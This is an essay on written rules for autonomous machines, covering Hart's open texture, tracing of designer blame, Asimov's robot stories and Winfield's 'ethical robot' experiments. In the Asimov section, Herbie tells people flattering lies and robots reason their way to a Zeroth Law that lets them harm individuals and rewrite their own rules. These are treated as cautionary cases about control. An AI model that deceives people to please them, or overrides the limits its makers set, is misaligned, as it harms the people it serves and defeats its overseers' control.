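# Behavioural rules for autonomous machines and the responsibility of their designers

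## Written rules for machines and the conditions for blaming a person

A behavioural rule for a machine is a written statement of what the machine must, may or must not do. Such rules matter most for autonomous machines, such as driverless cars, some weapons and household robots, which choose their own actions without a person approving each one. The best-known rules are fictional, the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories and tested through their plots. The newest are plain-language documents, sometimes called "constitutions", that developers write for AI models. People write all these rules in the hope that limits written down in advance can keep a machine's conduct under human moral control when nobody is supervising it.

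Suppose a household robot has a single rule, which is never to harm a person. A parent tells it to bring everybody something to drink. The robot makes tea and hands a cup to a four-year-old, who spills it and scalds her arm. Whether the robot broke its rule and who is responsible for the scald are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. If the programmers had turned "harm" into limits on hitting and crushing, the robot complied with every line of its code, but somebody may still owe the parents an explanation. The robot might instead have broken the rule because a heat sensor failed through a flaw that no test could have revealed, in which case nobody may deserve blame.

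Machines of roughly this kind are coming onto the market. Merritt (2026) reports that the company 1X has opened preorders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot with a built-in language model. Neo was not very autonomous at that point. Fortune (2026) reports that it did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test on its own, and that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controls it for complicated chores. According to the Artificial Corner blog post *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, 1X has built in safety systems that stop the robot from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. If so, the restriction that protects the child from hot tea also stops the robot from bringing the grandmother the cup she wanted.

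### Three places for a rule

Designers (the people who specify, program, train or test the machine) can put a rule in hand-written code. They translate "never harm a person" into tests that a computer can run, such as whether the arm's force is high enough that it must halt, or whether a cup is too hot to lift. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, gives the example of a cash machine, which checks the balance and caps the day's withdrawals. The programmers have already interpreted the rule, so the machine has little to do but measure and compare. This makes the code easy to audit but brittle. Moor describes a program that stores each year as two digits. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 and incorrectly after that, even though its code has not changed.

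With a logical filter, one program, the planner, proposes an action ("hand this cup to the person on the sofa"), and a separate program checks the proposal against constraints in formal logic, such as "if the object is hot and the recipient is a child, block". No action reaches the motors without passing this check, however opaque the planner is. The machine still chooses among the permitted actions, and it also has to translate the world into the filter's vocabulary. Some component must process the camera images and supply the labels "hot" and "child". If a label is wrong, the filter can let the cup through even when its reasoning is valid.

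The rule can also stay in ordinary language, for a learned model to interpret. A large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, takes the rule and a description of the scene and produces a verdict or a plan. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, has published a long text of this kind. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training, and that it combines broad principles with some hard constraints, such as a ban on help with bioweapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, clear rules make conduct more predictable, violations easier to identify, and the model harder to manipulate into bad behaviour, but they "often fail to anticipate every situation", and following them rigidly does damage where they no longer serve their goal.

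Rules written in plain text leave the most to the machine, because it must interpret the words as well as perceive the situation and choose an action. For example, the model's output determines in each case whether lukewarm cocoa counts as a harm, and nobody at the developer needs to have decided that beforehand.

### Why general words do not settle every case

Lawyers faced this difficulty long before engineers did. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of cases that share only some features with the standard one. Deduction can't classify these cases, because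 it needs as a premise the very point in dispute, which is whether the word applies. So "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". In court that person is a judge, a named official, whereas in the living room the decision is made by a program, or by a programmer who made it years earlier without ever seeing the child.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and argued that better drafting cannot remove it. Rule-makers don't know every combination of facts that will arise, so their own aim is partly unformed. The people who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars. They never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because they hadn't thought of such toys, so there is no hidden intention for a faithful reader to find. Whoever wrote "never harm a person" is in the same position with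 respect to the tea.

Pomona College's teaching notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), show how defining terms exactly can go wrong. If officials conclude from past cases that a vehicle is a thing for use on land, with four wheels, that can carry a person, then a ban on vehicles in the park allows helicopters to land there but keeps wheelchairs out. Hart objects that such frozen definitions settle future cases in advance but "in the dark". Hand-written code can only work this way. A learned model avoids the frozen definition, but nobody knows beforehand which cases it will include.

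Some flat rules work better than others, and Hart's explanation of the difference also applies to machines. A rule against killing works well because hardly anything outweighs a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. For carelessness that causes injury, lawmakers don't try to list the forbidden acts. They require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what that meant, because the burden of taking a precaution depends on the situation. Stopping to look for traffic is usually a small burden, but not when a man is bleeding to death in the car. "Never harm a person" is worded like the rule against killing but covers the kinds of situations that the rule on care was made for. Tea, stairs, scissors and swimming lessons all carry some risk, so a robot that refused every such risk would be useless.

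The American jurist Lon Fuller went further than Hart. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a military truck from the Second World War that stands on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is hard to believe that the rule excludes it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller's view as being that the wording of a rule is never enough to determine a legal result. If he is right, a machine that matches words to objects has no core of safe cases. It may get many cases right, but only because the words happen to agree with the rule's purpose. Hart and Fuller both thought that some cases need a decision that the words don't supply, but they disagreed about how many.

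### Four ways for a rule to fail

Vague words are only part of the trouble. Suppose that an investigator arrives after the scald and wants to know what went wrong.

The rules may not have covered the situation. A robot whose code covers only collisions has no instruction about hot liquids. Two rules may have conflicted: the robot must not harm anyone, but it must also obey the household, and the parent had said "everybody". The machine may have misperceived the facts because its vision software classified the child as an adult or the steaming cup as a cold one. Or the machine may have disregarded the rule, producing a plan to hand over the cup even though the rule was clear and the software had classified the child and the cup correctly.

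The injury to the child's arm is the same in all four cases, but the repairs differ. Rewriting the rules can fix a silence or a conflict once someone has discovered it, but it cannot fix a misperception. Disregard is rare with hand-written code, except through a bug, because the code itself produces the conduct. It is a real possibility with a learned model, because the text influences the output without determining it. If a learned model handed over the tea, its behaviour alone may not show whether it applied a narrow reading of "harm" or the rule had no effect on it.

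### Blame, explanation and payment

The word "responsible" is no clearer than "vehicle". In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxins. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, and the tube breaks, killing colleagues. She is responsible only in the sense that she caused the deaths. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, and disapproval or punishment would be appropriate. In either case, her job gives her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, which Lauwaert and Oimann call role responsibility.

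Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and face their judgement, with or without blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness. After the scald, the manufacturer may have to pay and its chief engineer may have to explain the design to a regulator, even if nobody deserves blame.

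The most obvious benefit of written rules is accountability. Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany also says the constitution contributes to accountability, although many of its parts are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Outsiders can hold a developer to a public text, but they can't learn from it whether anyone at the company deserves blame for a departure from it.

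Liability law also has difficulty with novel situations. According to Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, American courts release a negligent defendant if the accident was not reasonably foreseeable. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) describes more than a century of critics who object that a court can present almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how it describes the events.

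### Control, knowledge and tracing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives control and knowledge as the two conditions philosophers usually set for blameworthiness. The person must have acted freely and been aware, in some sense that philosophers dispute, of what she was doing and what might come of it. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers think it would not if it were his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. A designer who skips the safety tests may be in much the same position.

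The standard example of missing control is the drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home with impaired reflexes and runs over a pedestrian. At the moment of impact, Dan has no control over hitting the pedestrian, but he is still to blame because he controlled whether to get drunk and everybody knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. It grounds responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice that the person controlled, provided that she could reasonably foresee the outcome when she made the choice. Lauwaert and Oimann reason similarly about a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure and drives anyway.

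Tracing is the obvious way to connect a designer with what a machine does. The designer may be asleep in another country when the robot hands over the tea, but she controlled the specification earlier, and perhaps the tests.

Tracing her blame back to an earlier choice raises the question of how much she must have been able to foresee. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued against tracing with the example of Jeff, who at fifteen turns himself into a jerk to attract girls and, as a middle-aged manager, lays people off in a despicable way. Jeff seems blameworthy, but Vargas supposes that his character now leaves him no control over his manner, and no boy of fifteen could have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point. By that standard, nobody needs to foresee this child and this cup, only that the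 robot might well hand something dangerous to someone unable to handle it.

But if the reply describes the outcome coarsely enough ("some robot will hurt somebody somehow"), the outcome is foreseeable for every product ever sold, and every designer is to blame for every accident. How coarse the description can be is disputed. *More Trouble with Tracing*, a paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*, grants that the reply may work against Vargas's own examples but doesn't accept that this resolves the trouble with tracing.

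Negligence is harder still, because a negligent person never notices the risk that a reckless person knowingly takes. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray discusses a ship's captain who slips into a daydream on a familiar route and hits the rocks. She seems to be at fault, yet she never chose to daydream, so there is no obvious earlier choice to trace her fault back to. The philosopher Matt King argues that tracing negligence leads to a regress, because the earlier lapse was just as unwitting and needs a still earlier lapse behind it. Murray answers that there is more than one kind of negligence and that at least one kind does need tracing. Many design errors probably resemble the captain's lapse more than Dan's drinking, as when a team never thinks of children and so never decides to ignore them.

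### Why the machine does not take the blame

Moor sorts machines and people into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, like a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like an aircraft with a ground-proximity alarm. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model. If a robot that falls short of this standard malfunctions, Moor would repair or reprogram it. Lauwaert and Oimann add that blaming a thing is pointless if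 the blame cannot affect it, and they hold that present machines cannot suffer from blame.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield set a partly different condition, that a full agent must be able to account for its choices. His own robot, with its hard-coded rules about harm, could not do this. The test is less useful now that a language model can produce a fluent justification for serving the tea and another for refusing. Such a model is still not a fit target for blame, because there is no good evidence that it is conscious or that reproach can hurt it. Lauwaert and Oimann don't rule out that some later machine will have those capacities. Until then, only people can be blamed, and sometimes nobody can. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm, such as a war crime by an autonomous weapon, seems to warrant blame but no person meets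 the conditions for it.

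## Asimov's Three Laws, tested in his own stories

When Isaac Asimov began to write about robots in 1940, the stock plot was that somebody built a robot and it destroyed him. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov as saying that he had tired of this plot and wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers". Engineers fit dangerous machines with safeguards, so Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell worked out three for robots:

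1. A robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must obey "the orders given it by human beings", unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must "protect its own existence", as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The Laws are listed from highest to lowest priority. A robot must refuse an order to hurt somebody, but it must obey an order to take itself apart if nobody comes to harm as a result.

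In the early stories a single company, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, builds the Laws so deeply into its robots' brains that no robot can decide to break them. This premise excludes one kind of failure, in which a machine disregards a rule that clearly applies. Any failure must therefore come from vague words, conflicts between Laws, facts the robot doesn't know, or people. Clarke, an information technology consultant, read the stories as thought experiments about a design, and most of them work well that way.

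### A robot stuck on a circle

The Three Laws first appeared in print in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), a story in which they stop a robot from completing its task. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to Mercury to reopen a mining station. The equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends their only modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it hasn't come back. Its radio signal shows it running in a rough circle around the pool, and when the men get near, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan to them.

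Powell works out the cause. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law to make it unusually wary of danger. Donovan thought the errand was routine and casually told it to go and get some selenium, so the Second Law acts on it only weakly. Carbon monoxide is seeping out of the ground near the pool, and in that heat it corrodes the iron that robots are mostly made of. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until its tendency to turn back equals its tendency to go on.

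Asimov gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the balance works. Suppose that the danger is zero ten miles from the pool and rises by one unit with each mile towards it. Each unit of danger pushes an ordinary robot back with a strength of 1, and Speedy with a strength of 3. Donovan's casual order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 12 at any distance. At *x* miles from the pool, the push and pull on Speedy are equal when 3 × (10 − *x*) = 12, so *x* = 6.

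| Miles from the pool (invented) | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | goes forward |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | goes forward |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | balance |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | turns back |

If Speedy strays inwards, the push drives it back out, and if it strays outwards, the pull brings it back. The push and pull balance at every point six miles from the pool, so the robot can run along that ring but can't leave it. An ordinary robot, with a push of at most 10, would have reached the pool even on Donovan's casual order. Speedy would have reached it if the order had been stronger than 30. Both the strengthened Law and the weak order were necessary for the failure, and neither was unreasonable by itself.

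Donovan tries to drive Speedy off the ring by increasing the danger. The men have jars of oxalic acid thrown near Speedy, and the acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away, then drifts back as the gas disperses. In the invented numbers, two extra units of danger move the balance from six miles to eight, but only while the gas lasts. Powell realises that they need something outside both rules. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for only about twenty minutes, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The First Law is so much stronger than the other two that their balance no longer matters, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

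According to the wording of the Laws, Speedy should never have got stuck, because obedience outranks self-preservation and any order at all should have sent it to the pool. But the manufacturer built the Laws as adjustable strengths, which usually give the same results as a strict ranking, and then adjusted one of them. Anyone who checked only the text of the Laws would have missed this. The manufacturer had a decent reason for not building a strict ranking, under which a careless remark could send a machine worth as much as a battleship to its destruction.

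Powell tells Speedy afterwards that it wasn't its fault, and Asimov doesn't hold any person responsible. Donovan receives only a sigh. I think the story supports a slightly harsher verdict. The manufacturer had announced the strengthened Third Law in its advance notices, which Powell remembers, and Speedy had not yet been through its field tests. The men could therefore have foreseen that this robot might balk at danger, though they could hardly have foreseen that it would circle a pool singing. Whether that is enough to blame them depends on how broadly we may describe the outcome they needed to foresee, which is the same problem that Jeff's layoffs raised for tracing.

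Clarke compares the story to the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. A single Law can produce the same deadlock, for instance if two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. In Asimov's later novels, advanced robots escape the deadlock by picking an option at random and sticking to it. But Clarke points out that people may be unable to take back control from a machine capable of arbitrary decisions.

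### What counts as harm

"Liar!", another story reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), raises the question of what counts as harm, which nobody disputes in "Runaround", where the danger is death by sunlight. An unknown assembly error has produced Herbie, a robot that can read minds. When the mathematician Bogert asks whether the director, Lanning, has resigned, Herbie says yes because Bogert hopes it is true. Herbie has also deceived the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, who works out why. She has the men recite the First Law and asks them what kind of harm it forbids. Bogert answers that it forbids any kind. The law therefore also forbids hurting people's feelings or disappointing their hopes, and a robot that reads minds can see exactly which answers will do so.

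The wording of the Law had not changed. Earlier robots could not detect a wounded ego, so the people who wrote the Law had never had to decide whether "harm" included one. This is another example of Hart's open texture, but here the new case came from a new ability of the machine rather than a new kind of object in the park.

Herbie's lies also hurt people more in the end than the truth would have. Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, compare this with recommender algorithms, which give people what they like at once. They argue that these algorithms harm people later by keeping other opinions from them. The First Law contains no instruction for weighing a small harm today against a larger one next year.

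Calvin uses the same Law to take revenge on Herbie. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the robot's assembly, and Herbie knows, but they would feel humiliated if a machine told them. Calvin repeats to Herbie that it must tell them because silence hurts them, and must not tell them because the answer hurts them, until the robot breaks down for good.

Calvin's verdicts on Herbie conflict. Before the breakdown she says that nothing is wrong with the robot, "only with us", and afterwards she says that it deserved what it got. The earlier verdict is better, since Herbie was applying the Law as written. Herbie was also the only one who could say where the assembly had gone wrong, so by destroying the robot, Calvin made it much harder to trace the error to whoever had made it.

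### The missing half of the First Law

The First Law forbids a robot to stand by while somebody comes to harm. Coyne, in a blog post on the Laws, asks how far into the future a robot would have to see, and how much it would have to know, to be sure that a person was heading for harm before intervening. In "Little Lost Robot", also in *I, Robot*, the robots at a military research base intervene far too early. Physicists sometimes have to spend a short time in a weak field of gamma rays, which is safe for half an hour. The robots rush in to drag them out, and stronger fields destroy the robots' brains on the way. When the staff object, the robots answer that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to stay out doesn't help, because the First Law outranks the Second.

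So the government has the company build a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm. One of these robots then hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same type, and all 63 deny being the modified one.

Shortening the Law also weakens the half that remains, as Clarke explains. A modified robot may drop a heavy weight above a man because it knows that it is fast and strong enough to catch the weight in time, so dropping it harms nobody. Once the weight is falling, the danger comes from gravity, and the robot has no duty to protect the man from that.

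Here Asimov names the people who altered the rule and gives them excuses. General Kallner says that the base couldn't have done its work otherwise. Bogert, by then the company's mathematical director, says that the government offered a fortune and threatened to bring in laws against robots if the company refused. He adds that he had nothing to do with the order, and that nobody told Calvin but she couldn't have stopped it anyway. Calvin answers that the company had no right to alter the brains without a psychologist's approval and that she would have resigned.

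Responsibility is easier to trace in this story than in any of the others. Identifiable people chose to cut part of the rule, and Bogert says he knows what removing the First Law altogether would mean, although he insists that the company has "merely modified" it. Pressure from the government may reduce the company's share of the blame, but the decision was still deliberate. Secrecy makes things worse, because the company made all robots of this type without serial numbers to keep the modification quiet, and nobody can now pick out the dangerous one. Meanwhile, the government keeps defending robots to a hostile public by pointing to the unbreakable First Law. People outside the base can read the rule, but they can't find out that some robots no longer contain all of it.

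### A murder by innocent robots

A robot can apply the First Law only to what it knows. Clarke describes a murder that exploits this limit. Somebody tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The first robot doesn't know that anyone will drink the milk, and the second doesn't know what is in it. The person who drinks it dies, although neither robot has done anything it could recognise as harmful.

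The plot of Asimov's detective novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) depends on this weakness. A character accuses roboticists of a fraud on mankind because they leave out the most important words when they recite the First Law. Clarke reports that, with those words restored, the Law would only forbid a robot to cause an injury "to its knowledge" or to stand by "knowingly" while somebody comes to harm.

The missing words amount to the knowledge condition for blame, which excused John when he pressed what he thought was a light switch. Asimov applies this condition to robots explicitly in "Lenny" (1958), where a robot with a damaged mind breaks a man's arm while brushing it aside. The robot couldn't know the bone would break, and a character remarks that nobody blames a person who honestly can't tell good from evil.

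Excusing the robots in *The Naked Sun* leaves no responsibility gap, because the novel traces the killing to a human roboticist. He knowingly exploits the limits of what a robot knows, much as a poisoner might use an unsuspecting waiter, so he meets both conditions for blame. The novel has such a culprit because it is a murder mystery. Suppose instead that one member of a household tells a robot to put descaling fluid in a jug, and another, unaware of this, tells a different robot to bring the jug to the table. A guest drinks from it and dies, though nobody intended any harm. Investigators would then have to ask whether the designers should have made robots share what they know with one another, or check what they are serving.

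Clarke also notes that the household robots in the novel clear important evidence from the murder scene, because no human had thought to order them to preserve it. Asimov calls robots "logical but not reasonable". These robots broke none of the Laws, but they made it harder to find out who was responsible for the murder.

### The Zeroth Law

In the stories so far, the First Law protects individual people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that run the world's economy make errors on purpose. Clarke quotes the story's statement that a Machine can harm a human being only minimally, "and that only to save a greater number", an exception that the text of the First Law does not contain.

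Thirty-five years later, in *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made the exception a separate law, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. He called it the Zeroth Law because it ranks above the First, and he amended the other Laws to give way to it. A robot may therefore injure or kill a person if that is necessary to protect humanity.

In the novel, two robots reason their way to this law, and no human writes it. They notice that roboticists can already change the First Law's effect by redefining "human being" in a robot's memory, and one of them begins to say that robots might, under proper conditions, modify the Laws themselves. The thought nearly locks up its brain, and it can't finish the sentence. Later, when a robot sees a clear threat to mankind, it concludes that humanity as a whole matters more than any one person.

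A human roboticist objects that humanity is an abstraction, so nobody can point to it or see it injured, as they could with a man. The robot replies that it can point to humanity, because it can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population. This hardly answers the objection, because detecting humanity doesn't tell the robot what would harm it. One of the novel's robots makes a better criticism, that the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities rather than the individuals and certainties of the First Law. Clarke replies that harm to individuals was never certain either, but he agrees that harm to a whole population is much harder to estimate. He also thinks that robots with such a law would tend to treat people as a parent treats children, and might eventually count themselves as part of humanity, or as all of it.

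Asimov comes closest to a responsibility gap in these novels. Suppose a robot kills a man under the Zeroth Law and was wrong about the danger. The engineers never wrote that law and would not have approved it. They did choose to build machines that could reason about their own rules, so tracing can start from that choice. But they could have foreseen only that such machines might one day reach conclusions their makers disliked, and that is too little for blame on the finer-grained standards of foreseeability.

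### What Clarke concluded, and whether it follows

Clarke asked what the stories imply for people who build real systems. Many of his lessons concern the meaning of words. In the story "Risk", a robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" pulls with a robot's strength, bending the bar and ruining the controls of a hyperspace experiment. The term "human being" is a worse problem. A designer could define it by height, skin colour or accent, and a robot with a narrow definition could attack everybody outside it while still obeying the First Law. Clarke also wrote down the rules implicit in the stories, which brought the number of Laws from three to seven. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the Laws, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt from them. He expected a real drafting process to produce "fuzzy generalities" rather than rules a programmer could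 implement.

Other lessons concern people. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the managers of a great military computer distrust it, each for his own reasons, and adjust its data or settings without telling one another. The director quietly relies on his own judgement. The war ends in victory, but after a defeat each manager could have explained only his own part of the computer's output. Clarke recommended that the law assign responsibility for harm in advance, so that everyone involved takes care. This is easy in Asimov's fictional world, because the manufacturer usually leases out its robots and remains their owner. Clarke wrote that in most real jurisdictions it was very uncertain who would have to pay.

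He concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they started from, and that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

Asimov more or less admitted that he built the Laws to fail. Clarke quotes him as saying there was "just enough ambiguity" in their 61 words, which to his great relief always yielded another plot. He chose the robots in *I, Robot* because something went wrong with them, so the stories can't show how often the Laws fail. Many other robots in the same world may work without incident. One good counterexample does refute the claim that three short rules cover every case. That result is useful but weaker than Clarke's conclusion, since rules with known gaps can still prevent most of the harm, and the First Law does save Powell's life in "Runaround".

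Fiction has other limits as evidence. Powell correctly deduces what is wrong with Speedy because Asimov decided that he would, whereas someone investigating a real accident may never learn whether a conflict between rules or a bad sensor caused it. Asimov also gives his robots the ability to recognise people and understand spoken orders without having to work out how a designer would achieve this. When he clears Donovan or convicts a roboticist, he is judging facts that he invented. His verdicts may be sensible, but he didn't have to defend them against an opposing lawyer.

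Clarke admitted that it might seem unfair to analyse a literary device as an engineering specification, but argued that engineers had absorbed the Laws whether or not Asimov meant them to. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Anderson and Anderson's *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011) reports that people who hear about machine ethics often think Asimov has already supplied the ideal rules. According to Hedlund and Persson, in 2016 the European Parliament suggested the Laws as guiding principles for robots. One reason may be that the Laws are now much better known than the story they come from, as The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* notes, so people who have never heard of Speedy need to be told that the Laws fail.

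### Anderson's objection

In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues that the Laws would be the wrong rules even if they worked perfectly. She starts from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Its hero, Andrew, is a household robot that makes furniture, earns money and persuades a court to grant it freedom, although the Laws still bind it. When Andrew is on its way to the library, bullies order it to undress and then to take itself apart. It has to comply because the Laws rank obedience above self-preservation, and it can't defend itself because it might hurt them. A member of the family arrives just in time. The danger arises even though nothing has malfunctioned and no wording is unclear.

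One possibility Anderson considers is that a robot has moral standing, which means that others have to take its interests into account. Philosophers have proposed tests for this, such as the ability to suffer (Bentham), self-consciousness (Kant) or the ability to desire the thing one claims a right to (Tooley). Andrew passes most of them, so on this view the Laws wrongly make him a slave. Anderson thinks that Asimov had come to the same view and that he rejects his own Laws in the story. She accepts that the question would be very hard to settle for a real robot, because a sceptic could always say that somebody had programmed it to talk about freedom.

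Anderson also considers the possibility that robots have no moral standing, and applies Kant's view of animals. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that a person who is cruel to them becomes hard towards other people. By the same reasoning, people would learn to be cruel under the Laws, which let anyone abuse a robot. In the story, the bullies do go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew.

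This second half of the argument seems weaker to me. It rests on a claim about human psychology, and Anderson's evidence for it is Kant's opinion and a scene Asimov made up. By her own account, it becomes stronger the more a robot resembles a human, so it has little force for a mechanical arm in a warehouse. And if the problem is cruelty to robots, a law against wrecking them might address it without changing the Second Law.

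Anderson's alternative to the Laws is more relevant to unforeseen situations. Like Moor, she distinguishes machines with built-in limits from machines that apply principles themselves. One sign of the second kind is that they can reach a judgement in a dilemma that is new to them. She prefers to base the principles on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. A designer can add to such a list or amend it when it gives a wrong answer, but unlike Asimov's ranking, it doesn't settle which duty takes priority when two conflict. Anderson suggests that a machine could learn this by generalising from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Such a machine might avoid getting stuck in a circle as Speedy did, but because nobody would have written a rule putting one duty above another, its designers could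 no longer point to one.

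## The Bristol robots that were given a First Law

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and two colleagues built a robot that could work out, in a very simple setting, when another robot was about to come to harm. Asimov never had to explain how a robot would do this for a person. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the small wheeled machine, which leaves its own route to keep another robot from falling into a hole. Winfield and his colleagues note that its rule matches the First Law "remarkably well", but they don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

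The "human" was a second robot of the same type, called H, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. The rescuing robot was called A, after Asimov. A tracking system supplied A with H's position and direction, and the experimenters gave A the hole's location. H could steer around obstacles but had no information about the hole, so it drove straight at it. A could not warn H or pull it back. It could only move into H's path so that H's obstacle avoidance would turn H aside.

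### The consequence engine

Winfield calls the part of the system that predicts harm a consequence engine. It is a simulator containing a model of A, of H and of the arena. Twice a second it loads the current positions and headings of both robots. For each action A could perform next, it then simulates the following ten seconds to check whether either robot ends up in the hole. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds, or thirty actions, in each half-second. It was too demanding for the robot's own computer, so the team ran it on a laptop and sent the results over WiFi. The engine passes its scores to A's ordinary controller, which steers the robot and can do so without them.

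The robot uses these predictions to choose an action by a simple rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with four possible actions, scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), where 4 is a low-speed collision.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
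|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | only the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | a slow collision, and nobody falls in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | only the human falls in |

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they aren't equal, the first part of the rule doesn't apply. The lowest score is 4, so the robot goes ahead right and collides with the human, even though it could have stood still at no risk to itself. With no human nearby, only the robot's own scores would matter, and it could either go left or stand still. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the 4 actually stands for obstacle avoidance, without any contact.

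Oddly, if all four of the human's scores were 10, they would count as "equally safe", and the robot would look after itself. That is reasonable if the human is beyond help, but the scores are predictions, and a robot that wrongly predicted that it was too late would not try to help.

The robot in the arena scored a grid of thirty points around the hole instead of using this four-line table. It added two influences, one drawing A towards its goal and a stronger one drawing it towards any robot in danger. Asimov's manufacturer built Speedy the same way, with strengths in place of a strict ranking, although here the team chose strengths that kept the ranking intact. In 2025 Winfield also described the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. The combined scores in the table are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so adding gives the same answer as the written rule. But if getting in the human's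 way scored 7 for the robot instead of 4, the total for that action would be 11. A robot that added the scores would then let the human fall, whereas the written rule would still require a rescue.

### One proxy human, then two

In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. It went around the hole every time. In the second trial H was heading for the hole as well. A set off for its goal, changed course when the engine predicted that H would fall, turned H aside and then went on to the goal. It succeeded in every run. The engine wrongly assumed that H would keep going in a perfectly straight line, but a new prediction every half-second corrected the error as A got closer.

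Winfield writes in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the team then felt the paper needed something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second proxy human, H2, and started both proxy humans at the same distance from the hole, facing it. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The published paper reports the same results as percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

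In the 14 trials in which A saved neither robot, the videos showed that it had enough time to save one. It would start towards H, turn towards H2 almost at once, and lose so much time that both went into the hole, even though it could have saved either by continuing. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine made a new decision every half-second and kept no record of the previous one, so A could abandon a rescue it had begun.

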